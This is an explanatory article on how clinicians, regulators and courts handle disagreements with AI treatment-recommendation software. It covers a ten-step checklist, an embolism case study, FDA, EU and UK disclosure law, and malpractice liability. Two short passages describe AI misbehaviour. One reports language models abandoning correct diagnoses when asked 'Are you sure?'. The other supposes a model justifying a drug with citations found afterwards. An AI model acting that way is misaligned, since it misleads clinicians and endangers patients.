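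Pozzi and colleagues point out that a doctor asked for a second opinion may suggest a third treatment, and that waiting for her may harm the patient. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* recommends first examining the inputs, the evidence and the system's intended use, then seeking another method or a second opinion when the stakes justify it. That is a better default than sending every disagreement to a colleague.

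### Ten steps, and the reason for each

Pozzi and colleagues advise against any standard procedure for resolving disagreements between doctor and software, because the causes vary too much. The steps below can help find the cause, but they don't determine whose choice to follow. The doctor can skip any step that could not change her decision, but she should always check for danger and record what she chose.

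1. Check both drugs for danger, including allergies, interactions, contraindications and the dose. No track record makes a dangerous drug acceptable. Most doctors in the simulated intensive care ward stopped extreme doses, but an interaction with something the patient buys without a prescription is easier to miss.

2. Check the data the system read. A wrong weight or an old blood result can explain the disagreement without any dispute about medicine. If the doctor corrects the value and the suggestion changes, she may have nothing left to resolve. She should not adjust correct values until the software agrees with her, which, as Kempt and Nagel warn, would only confirm what she already thought.

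3. Ask what the system lacks, such as records from another hospital. The doctor should also ask what she might have missed herself, since the software may have used a result that she hasn't read.

4. Check that the patient resembles those the developers tested the system on, and that they intended it for this decision. Its accuracy in otherwise healthy adults says little about a patient with kidney failure.

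5. Ask what outcome the system pursues. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* warns that a system prompted from an insurer's perspective may favour different outcomes from one prompted from a patient's, even with the same clinical facts.

6. Compare both choices with the guidelines. A guideline gives reasons that the doctor can examine. If the developers built the software from that guideline, though, the two are not independent and their agreement adds little.

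7. Consult a pharmacist or colleague if a mistake could do serious harm. It helps to describe the patient before mentioning either drug, so that the opinion is independent. Asking a language model "Are you sure?" is no substitute. The same framework describes a test of ten models on diagnosis in which that question lowered their overall accuracy, with more answers changing from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

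8. Discuss the options with the patient, who may know the missing fact and may weigh the risks differently from either the doctor or the developers.

9. Record the choice and the reason. Otherwise a colleague on the next shift may assume that the doctor overlooked the suggestion, and give the drug. The record may also matter in a legal claim.

10. Report suspected faults. One doctor sees a single odd suggestion, while the hospital can find out whether it keeps happening. The team that runs the software should hear first, and regulators also accept reports, through the Yellow Card scheme in Britain and MedWatch in the United States. A disagreement alone isn't a fault, but wrong data or dangerous advice may be.

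### One patient, two endings

Pozzi and colleagues drew up a case with help from clinical experts in which a 75-year-old patient arrives at the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. He has chronic kidney disease and has had gut bleeding before. A scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, but it is small and in one of the smaller arteries.

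An imaginary system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots growing, for a man with a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Dr Parker would give no drug and monitor him closely. Both choices are cautious, but the first guards against death from the clot and the second against bleeding. As many as 30% of people with an untreated pulmonary embolism may die. However, a clot this small may not need treatment, especially in someone who bleeds easily, and guidelines leave the decision to the doctor.

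PE-TER performs about as well as human clinicians, and hospitals have used it for more than five years. If Dr Parker is as accurate as PE-TER, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree, so she has to look for the answer in the details of the case.

Suppose she finds no allergy or interacting drug, and PE-TER has used that day's blood results. She then asks what she might have missed, and realizes she had assumed the bleed was recent, when it happened nine years ago, from an ulcer that has since healed. She also orders a leg ultrasound, which PE-TER did not have, and it shows a second clot in a thigh vein. A piece of that clot could break off and cause a larger embolism.

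PE-TER is designed to prevent deaths, new clots and serious bleeding over three months, which are also Dr Parker's aims. Its developers tested it on many people over 70 with kidney disease. The guidelines less readily allow monitoring alone when a patient also has a clot in the thigh. A pharmacist recommends an anticoagulant and a dose suited to the patient's kidneys.

The patient is worried because he had a bad experience with anticoagulants years ago. Dr Parker explains that the second clot has changed the balance of risks, and he agrees to treatment with a blood test in three days. She accepts PE-TER's suggestion and records the thigh clot as her reason. She has found no fault to report. The best argument for the drug came from a scan that was not available to PE-TER, but she might not have ordered the scan if she had agreed with the suggestion from the start.

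Now suppose the same patient tells Dr Parker his stools have been black since yesterday, a sign that his gut may be bleeding again. PE-TER's latest haemoglobin value is three weeks old, and a new test shows a sharp fall. A full dose of an anticoagulant could kill the patient, so the danger check alone rules it out.

She still has to make sure her own plan is safe, because leaving a clot untreated is also risky. This time the ultrasound shows no clot in his legs. When she enters the new haemoglobin value, PE-TER still recommends the full dose because it has no way to record black stools. None of its test patients were actively bleeding, so its advice doesn't apply to him. No guideline would recommend a full dose during a serious bleed without dealing with the bleeding first, and a gastroenterologist agrees that she should withhold the dose.

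The patient understands that he has a clot and that treating it today would be more dangerous than watching it. Dr Parker writes:

> PE-TER suggested full-dose anticoagulation. I am withholding it because of black stools since yesterday and a sharp fall in haemoglobin. PE-TER used a three-week-old result. The leg ultrasound was clear, and gastroenterology agrees. The plan is to review tonight and repeat the leg ultrasound in one week.

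She also reports that PE-TER used an old blood result without showing its date and did not ask about current bleeding. Both problems could affect other patients.

Pozzi and colleagues suggest another ending, in which Dr Parker gives a short course of anticoagulant. This might suit the patient if his bleed were old and his legs were clear of clots. She would be following neither PE-TER's advice nor her original plan, but the disagreement would still have influenced the treatment.

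### When minutes matter

A doctor treating a patient in shock can't work through ten steps. She should still check for danger first, because this takes seconds and prevents the worst mistakes. She should then read the key facts aloud, such as the patient's weight and the dose, so that the nurse preparing the drug can catch an error.

A doctor can immediately start any part of the suggested treatment that she would also have chosen. For the rest, she should prefer treatments she can reverse. She can stop a heparin infusion if the patient bleeds, and its effect wears off within hours. A thrombolytic, which dissolves clots and can cause severe bleeding, is much harder to reverse, so a suggestion to give one needs stronger support.

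Whether to wait for a colleague depends on how much harm the delay would do. In the earlier example, the colleague's vote raised the chance of choosing the right drug in a disagreement from 63% to 70%. Waiting is worthwhile only if the delay would do less than about 7% of the harm that the wrong drug would do. A five-minute phone call is easily worthwhile for most antibiotics in a stable patient, but probably not for a patient whose heart is about to stop.

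Experiments provide little evidence about how doctors respond when a system suggests a drug they would not have chosen. Festor and colleagues planned about seven minutes for each patient in their simulated ward and put the doctors under no time pressure. The doctors' success in stopping dangerous doses may not carry over to a real emergency.

Hospitals can therefore make some of these decisions in advance. They could set maximum doses that require a second person's approval to exceed, and name a pharmacist or senior doctor who will answer at once. After the emergency, the doctor should return to the steps she skipped, because many drugs she started in a hurry can still be changed an hour later.

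## What must a system disclose under the law?

A doctor who doubts a suggested drug can check which data the software used and which patients its developers tested it on only if the maker discloses this. American law gives makers an incentive to do so, because software that lets a clinician review the basis of its advice can avoid regulation as a medical device. European law classes most software that recommends treatment as a medical device and specifies what its maker must provide.

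### When advice counts as a device in the United States

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and devices, explains how it reads the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued this guidance on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January with a version that made a minor correction. The guidance is only a recommendation, but the statute behind it is binding. To count as non-device CDS, software must meet all four of the statute's criteria:

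1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from measuring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

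The first two criteria are about the data the software uses. Software that suggests a drug from a single blood glucose result can qualify, because that result is medical information. FDA treats the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, which disqualifies software that uses it. The third criterion excludes software that advises patients, so a hospital chatbot that recommended treatments to them would be a device.

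In one of FDA's examples, software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin is not a device. In another, FDA does treat software as a device when it estimates how likely a patient is to have digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote if the risk is high, because that advice is both specific and urgent.

A product that fails a criterion, for example because doctors cannot check its advice themselves, is not banned, but its maker has to meet the requirements for devices. These can include getting FDA clearance or approval before selling it.

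### A basis that the clinician can review

The fourth criterion comes closest to a demand for reasons. To satisfy it, FDA recommends that makers disclose:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the data it needs, why they are relevant, how to obtain them and how good they must be
- how the developers built and validated the algorithm, in plain language, including the general method, the data they relied on and the results of clinical studies
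- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any data that are missing, corrupted or unexpected

A maker can write the first three items once, in the product's labelling, and only the last has to change from patient to patient. Makers may take a different approach, as long as the clinician can still review the basis of the advice.

The FDA gives two similar examples with opposite results. In the first, software ranks approved chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. It shows the doctor how the developers selected the studies, identifies the full reports and summarises the strength of each one. It also explains the ranking, shows which studies best match the patient and lists the drugs' warnings and contraindications. This software meets the fourth criterion.

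In the second example, software ranks depression treatments in much the same way and clearly identifies the patient data it used. But it does not provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient or give the warnings. FDA would regulate it as a device.

The maker doesn't have to reveal the formula behind the ranking in either example. The doctor needs the evidence and a way to see how it applies to her patient. A maker can keep its code secret, but it must still describe the underlying sources in plain language, however complex the software is.

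The FDA sometimes expects more detail about the individual recommendation. One of its examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, which concerns testing rather than treatment. The developers trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but the software fails the fourth criterion because it does not adequately disclose its inputs, gives too little detail about the training and validation data, and does not let the doctor find out which key variables influenced the advice. A maker could respond by adding a feature attribution, although attributions did little to help clinicians in the prescribing experiments.

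One weakness of the criterion is that it depends on what the maker intends the clinician to be able to do. FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases", so software could meet the criterion with information that most doctors never open or that does not help them notice a bad recommendation.

FDA's recommendations also do not include a test of whether an explanation reflects how the software chose the treatment. A language model could recommend a drug and only then search for guidelines to support it. There is a good argument that citations added afterwards should not count, because the statute refers to the basis for the recommendation. FDA's examples do not include a product like this, so its makers have little guidance.

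### Why urgent advice fails

In FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth criterion, no matter how much it discloses, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The agency also expects automation bias to increase under time pressure.

Whether FDA enforces device requirements against predictive software can depend on how far ahead the software predicts. FDA does not intend to enforce them against software that uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to predict a patient's future risk of heart disease. If the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, FDA will regulate it. A sepsis alarm is also a device, even if it uses only information in the patient's record.

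The rule is sensible, since an explanation that no one has time to read offers little protection. But urgency varies with the patient as well as the product. A clinician advised to change an antibiotic may have an hour to consider it for one patient with pneumonia and five minutes for another whose blood pressure is falling. The maker has to state an intended use for the product as a whole, and if a hospital uses it in more urgent cases, clinicians won't have the time for review on which the exemption is based.

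### One recommendation instead of a list

The FDA reads the third criterion as covering software that offers options, not software that gives a specific treatment or directive. This could encourage a maker to add poor alternatives just to produce a list when only one drug suits the patient.

Under the 2026 guidance, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that recommends a single option, even though they apply, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy is called enforcement discretion. In one example, software recommends a specific approved antibiotic for a clinician to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. FDA would regulate the software if it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.

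The example allows more than the rule it illustrates. Several antibiotics are often appropriate for the same infection, and FDA does not explain who decides that only one is appropriate. A maker could argue that its software recommends a single drug because the others are worse, but those other drugs can still be appropriate.

The pneumonia prompt in the INSPIRE trials resembles FDA's example because it used similar patient data to suggest one standard antibiotic. A company selling such a prompt would still have to meet the fourth criterion. Showing the doctor the estimated risk of a resistant infection would help, but the doctor would also need to know how the developers had tested the estimate and whether any of the patient's records were missing.

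FDA can change its enforcement policy more easily than Congress can change the statute. A company that relies on that policy is therefore in a less secure legal position than one whose software meets all four of the statute's criteria.

### Model cards, and their removal

A separate American rule required disclosure whether or not the software was a medical device. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record systems, and its HTI-1 rule took effect on 11 March 2024, according to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*. The rule covered predictive decision support, meaning technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, recommendation or similar output. This definition did not depend on the technology's risk, according to DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program*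 (2023). It would probably include language models that record-system developers supplied to support decisions, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI*.

Developers had until 31 December 2024 to provide "source attributes", which became known as a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the software's output, its intended uses, the uses it was not suitable for, and descriptions of its training and test data. Developers also had to let users find out whether the software used particular demographic data or social circumstances. The information had to be in plain language, on the screen or behind a link. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) notes that the duty applied to tools supplied as part of certified systems, so it did not cover models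 that hospitals had built for themselves.

Certification is voluntary for developers, but American hospitals and physicians need certified systems to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The rule could therefore affect most American hospitals and physicians through a small number of software companies.

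A model card describes a system as a whole and doesn't explain individual recommendations. A doctor might learn from it that developers had tested a dosing model on very few people over 80, but not why the model recommended a particular dose for her 82-year-old patient. This information would still help with several of the checks she should make when she disagrees with the software. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and developers, "show me the source attributes!"

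In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish the cards. The proposal, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels and argued that they could show whether a system was likely to produce biased or incorrect conclusions. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association also asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged. Hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures they would have to do more of the vetting themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory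 Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It removed 14 criteria instead of 34, but it abolished all the model-card duties from 28 December 2026. Developers also no longer have to meet the programme's requirements for managing the risks of predictive tools. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), ONC drew on developers' reports that most clinical users had not engaged with what the requirements produced.

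Low use is believable, because few doctors will open a page about training data during a ward round, but it is a weak reason to abolish the cards. The person who most needs a card is probably the pharmacist or safety officer deciding whether the hospital should adopt the software, and she may read it only once. The Attorney General argues from what the cards could reveal, which is not evidence that they prevented harm or changed what hospitals bought.

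Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. A large chain will probably get it, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. ONC had presented the source attributes as a way to help clinicians comply with federal rules against discrimination in the use of decision support. Nondiscrimination law still applies, but without them a hospital may now find it harder to learn whether a tool used race or was tested mainly on one group. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

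### What the European Union requires

The European Union has no general exemption for software that lets a doctor review the basis for its recommendations. In 2017, in a case brought by the French trade body Snitem and Philips France, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software that uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. The FDA lists drug interaction and allergy alerts among its examples of non-device clinical decision support, so the same alert can be a medical device in the EU but not in the United States.

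Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is generally at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a person's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent certifier, called a notified body, must assess devices in class IIa or above before they can be sold. The 2024 AI Act classes AI as "high-risk" if it is a medical device that needs this assessment. Most AI that recommends a drug or dose is therefore high-risk.

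Article 13 of the Act requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that the hospital using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. They must also describe the data it needs and the measures for human oversight. They must describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not require a particular kind of explanation for each recommendation. A maker might comply by providing good instructions and a clear display, without a feature attribution or a readable model.

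Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people supervising it can understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The hospital must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An "override" button alone is not enough, because a junior doctor who needs permission to depart from the software's recommendation lacks the authority the law requires.

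The duties in Articles 13 and 14 have not yet taken effect for medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that amendments moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as software that evaluates emergency calls, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, including medical devices.

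A maker can combine the documents for the AI Act with those for device law, and the notified body can assess both together, so the maker does not need two separate approvals. This may change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of device law under which the Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices. The Commission could then introduce similar requirements through device law.

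### Can a patient demand an explanation?

The AI Act's right to explanation of individual decision-making (Article 86) would not help most patients who want to know why software recommended their drug. It covers decisions based on high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, and the list does not include treatment recommenders that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. The health-related uses on the list include deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, pricing health insurance and triaging emergency patients.

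Suppose a hospital used AI to triage a woman with chest pain, and she waited four hours as a result. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, if the decision significantly affected her and she believed it had harmed her health, she could ask the hospital for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 would not give her that right if another program then recommended the wrong anticoagulant.

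The date from which a patient could use Article 86 is less clear than the dates for Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the 2026 amendments postponed, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. But the right it gives applies only to systems classed as high-risk, and the classification rules for listed uses do not apply until December 2027, so a patient would probably have difficulty relying on it before then.

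Data protection law can also require disclosure. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Article 22 defines these as decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions can generally use health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

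The Court of Justice explained what that information should look like in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated the customer a poor risk. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough.

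The last suggestion is a counterfactual explanation. The words "actually applied" imply that the explanation must be faithful to how the system used the patient's data. A plausible but inaccurate explanation from a language model would not satisfy the ruling.

The credit company had argued that its method was a trade secret, but the court ruled that this did not automatically defeat the request. A company that claims an explanation would reveal a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The maker of a secret dosing formula could expect the same treatment.

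In most prescribing, however, a doctor makes the decision, so it is not based solely on automated processing. A patient cannot use the ruling just because her doctor consulted software. This could change if the doctor's approval were a formality. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a treatment recommendation might count as an automated decision if nurses always gave the recommended dose and a doctor signed the orders in bulk at the end of the shift. A court would have to look at what the staff did, not just at a policy stating that doctors remain in charge.

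Even if no automated decision was made, a patient can ask for a copy of her personal data. The copy could show which dose the software recommended, if the hospital recorded it, and whether the weight on her record was correct. It would not give the reason for the dose, so she would have to ask her doctor, who has a duty to discuss the benefits, risks and alternatives regardless of how the software works.

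### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Software that calculates or recommends treatment for an individual patient is usually a medical device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. These rules come from older European law and put much decision-support software in the lowest class, where manufacturers can declare their own products compliant. In 2022 the government announced plans to move more software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

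In 2024, the MHRA, FDA and Health Canada published non-binding joint principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. They encourage makers to tell users about a device's purpose, performance, limits and, where possible, its logic. In England, NHS safety standards require makers of health software to keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, and hospitals must do the same for how they use the software. A safety case should cover what happens if the software recommends a dangerous dose, but it does not have to explain why the software recommended any particular dose.

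For patients, British data protection law still resembles the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions, which it defines as those made without "meaningful human involvement". That test suits prescribing well, because it counts a doctor who reviews the patient as involved, but probably not one who signs fifty orders without reading them. If a significant decision is automated, the patient must be able to get information about it, contest it and ask a person to intervene. British courts can consider the Austrian credit ruling but do not have to follow it.

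### A sepsis-dosing tool under both systems

The AI Clinician recommends one dose of fluid and one of vasopressor for the next four hours. A similar tool sold in the United States would have trouble meeting any of the criteria for non-device clinical decision support.

| FDA criterion | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Probably fails | Repeated heart rate and blood pressure readings from a monitor can form a pattern |
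| 2. Medical information only | Probably fails | The same repeated readings are not the kind of information this criterion covers |
| 3. Recommendations, not directives | Fails | It gives a single dose, although doctors disagree about the right one |
| 4. Reviewable basis | Fails | Treating a patient in shock is urgent, and the patient states have no clinical meaning that a doctor could review |

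The tolerance for single recommendations would not help, because it applies only when just one option is clinically appropriate, and in sepsis several combinations of fluid and vasopressor may be reasonable. FDA accepts a program as non-device CDS if it interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several options for intravenous fluid. The company could move closer to that example by using occasional test results, offering several options and limiting the tool to stable patients. But that would be a different product, and it would be of little use for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing.

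The company would therefore have to take the sepsis tool through device regulation. Adding a feature attribution would not avoid this, because the decision would be just as urgent. The FDA would assess whether the tool was safe and effective for its intended use, and estimates from old records would be weak evidence for a system that might change the treatment of very sick patients.

If the company supplied the tool as part of a certified record system, the 2024 rule would also have required a model card. The card could have disclosed, as the AI Clinician's publications did, that the training patients came from a single Boston hospital. From 28 December 2026, a hospital that wants a card will have to get one through its contract or rely on the information available under device regulation.

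In the European Union, the tool would be a medical device. It seems most likely to fall into Class III, because the wrong dose of a vasopressor can kill. A notified body would examine the clinical evidence, and the company would have to publish a summary of the tool's safety and clinical performance. Making the tool's reasons easier to review would not exempt the company from these requirements.

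From August 2028, unless the law changes again, the company would also have to meet Articles 13 and 14. It might explain in its instructions that the tool is optimized for 90-day survival, that it groups patients by four-hour averages, and that in some patient states very few doctors had given the recommended dose. The screen would have to let the doctor reject the dose, and her training would have to cover automation bias. If the company cannot state how well the tool works for patients with kidney failure, it should disclose this in the instructions.

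The patient would have no claim under Article 86, and normally no right under the GDPR to learn the logic of the recommendation, because the doctor decides. If the hospital connected the tool to an infusion pump that changed the vasopressor dose without anyone reviewing it, the hospital would first need a legal basis for making such a decision automatically with health data. The patient or his representative could then ask how the tool had used his data. A useful answer might be that the dose would have been half as large if his blood pressure had been 10 points higher.

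## Who is legally liable when the advice is followed or ignored?

A patient seeking compensation over a dose that software recommended usually has to sue for negligence. She must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Finding out how the software arrived at the dose does not entitle her to compensation.

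Doctors owe a duty to the patients they treat, so most disputes are about the other elements of negligence. A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances. According to *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Canadian courts compare the doctor with a reasonable and prudent physician of similar specialty and training, and allow for the setting and available resources. In England, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did and that opinion withstands logical analysis.

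Causation is often harder to prove than breach, because the patient must normally show that the mistake more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose 10 of every 100 similar patients die on the usual dose and 15 die on the dose the software recommended. If a patient dies on the recommended dose, the chance that the dose was responsible is roughly

(15 − 10) ÷ 15 = 33%

Her family would probably lose, even if giving that dose was careless. If 25 in 100 patients died on the recommended dose, the figure would be (25 − 10) ÷ 25 = 60%, and they could win. Some American states also compensate a lost chance of recovery. But every version of the calculation requires an estimate of how patients would have done on the other dose, and no one has a good estimate for sepsis.

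### Eight combinations of advice and decision

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked out how American malpractice law would probably treat a doctor who receives advice from software. Their example is a woman with ovarian cancer who needs chemotherapy. The cases differ in whether the software recommends the standard dose or a nonstandard one, whether the recommendation is right for this patient, and whether the doctor follows it or gives the other dose.

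| Software recommends | For this patient, that is | Doctor | Patient | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Right | Follows | Does well | No liability |
| Standard dose | Right | Ignores | Harmed | **Liability** |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Follows | Harmed | No liability |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Ignores | Does well | No liability |
| Nonstandard dose | Right | Follows | Does well | No liability |
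| Nonstandard dose | Right | Ignores | Harmed | No liability |
| Nonstandard dose | Wrong | Follows | Harmed | **Liability** |
| Nonstandard dose | Wrong | Ignores | Does well | No liability |

The patient is harmed in four of the eight rows, and the doctor is probably liable in the two where she gave a nonstandard dose. The software's recommendation doesn't change any of the results.

A doctor who wants to avoid being sued should therefore use the software only to confirm the standard dose, and give that dose even when the software recommends another. But she then ignores the advice that could improve care most. Suppose the standard dose harms 20 of every 100 patients, and nonstandard doses chosen by the software would harm only 15. Following the software would harm fewer patients, but all 15 could argue that the doctor departed from accepted practice, while none of the 20 harmed by the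 standard dose would have a good claim. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes a warning from Price and his co-authors that doctors may reject better recommendations for this reason, sometimes to the patient's detriment.

The table is based on a single standard dose, but often there isn't one. When competent doctors disagree, as they do about fluids and vasopressors in sepsis, several doses can meet the standard of care, and the doctor has more freedom to accept or reject the software's suggestion.

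### How the standard could change

The standard of care depends largely on what competent doctors do, so it will shift if enough of them start to follow software's recommendations. This would probably happen separately for each clinical use. Following the software might become standard for choosing antibiotics years before it does for chemotherapy dosing, helped by guidelines, specialist societies or regulatory approval.

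Doctors who follow nonstandard advice would probably benefit first. Many American courts accept a treatment that a respectable minority of doctors use. Once a respectable minority follows a system, a doctor who gave a nonstandard dose on its advice could rely on that rule, and the seventh row of the table might change to "no liability". The rule also protects doctors who keep to older practice, so the sixth row would change later, if at all. HealthExec, a healthcare news site, quotes the same prediction from the 2019 article, that relying on AI will become a defence well before rejecting it leads to liability.

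Some commentators expect the sixth row to change too. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes an emerging argument that a doctor could be negligent for not using highly accurate software that would have prevented her error. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, using AI is not yet customary, and failing to use it is not yet negligent.

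Even if following the software's advice became normal practice, that would not excuse doctors who followed it blindly. A competent doctor would not give a tenfold overdose because the software recommended it. Courts would still have to decide how much checking to expect when the software gives no reasons. They might require only checks that a doctor can make without knowing the reasons, such as whether the software had the patient's correct weight and whether its makers tested it on similar patients.

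### How members of the public judge the doctor

In an American malpractice trial, the jury usually decides whether the doctor acted reasonably, and jurors may not reason as the table suggests. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with the ovarian cancer case in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. They recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356, after excluding those who failed comprehension checks and a few others.

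Each participant read one of four versions. A hospital's routine, fully approved AI system recommended either the standard dose (900 mg every three weeks) or 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in all four versions. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

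Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with new American participants and German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They also ran it with German physicians from 2023 into 2024, because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion on the standard of care is often decisive.

| Participants | Standard dose, as advised | Nonstandard dose, as advised | Standard dose, against advice | Nonstandard dose, against advice |
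|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | about 6.1 | 5.79 | 5.31 |

The software's recommendation mattered more than accepted practice to the Americans in the 2020 study. They rated both the standard and the nonstandard dose 1.22 points lower when the software had advised against it. Whether or not the software supported the dose given, they rated the standard dose only 0.68 points higher than the nonstandard one. Under the legal analysis, by contrast, the standard dose should protect the doctor equally well whether or not the software agreed.

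Participants in a study by Tobia and colleagues judged doctors who had followed wrong advice less harshly than doctors who had rejected correct advice. Tobia and colleagues conclude that the law is unlikely to discourage doctors from using software that recommends treatments, and may encourage them to use it.

Tacconelli and colleagues report that their American results replicate the earlier ones. The order of the four ratings is the same, but the differences are much smaller. In 2023, the software's support raised ratings by 0.42 points and the standard dose raised them by 0.29. Attitudes to AI may have changed in three years, or the samples may have differed in some other way. When the software recommended the nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting that advice now received statistically equivalent ratings, so a doctor would have had little legal reason to prefer either.

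The German physicians were more lenient overall than the American public, by about two-thirds of a point. They rated accepting the software's advice equally highly for both doses. Tacconelli and colleagues fit the same model to all three groups, in which both accepted practice and the software's advice count. For the physicians, though, only the effect of accepting or rejecting the advice was statistically significant. With 248 participants, all from academic hospitals, the study could easily have missed an effect of the dose. It therefore doesn't establish that German court experts care about the software and not the standard of care.

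Unlike real jurors, participants in these experiments heard no expert witnesses and did not discuss the case with one another. In the 2023 study, they were also told to assume that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which is often the hardest thing to prove. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, but lawyers base settlements on what they expect a jury would do, so lay opinion can still influence the result.

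### Radiologists who disagreed with the software

The other jury experiments are about diagnosis. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits. The radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in one case and an abnormality in a patient's chest in the other. The researchers randomly assigned participants to hear nothing about AI, to hear that AI had also missed the problem, or to hear that AI had found it. Some also learned how often the AI was wrong.

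In the stroke case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no one mentioned AI. That fell to half when the AI had also missed the bleed and rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. When the AI had missed the bleed and participants learned how often its all-clear results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, believes people assume AI gets everything right and are more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

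A doctor who rejected the software's drug recommendation might want the jury to hear how often the software was wrong. But if the software had been right 99% of the time for similar patients, the patient's lawyer could use that figure against the doctor.

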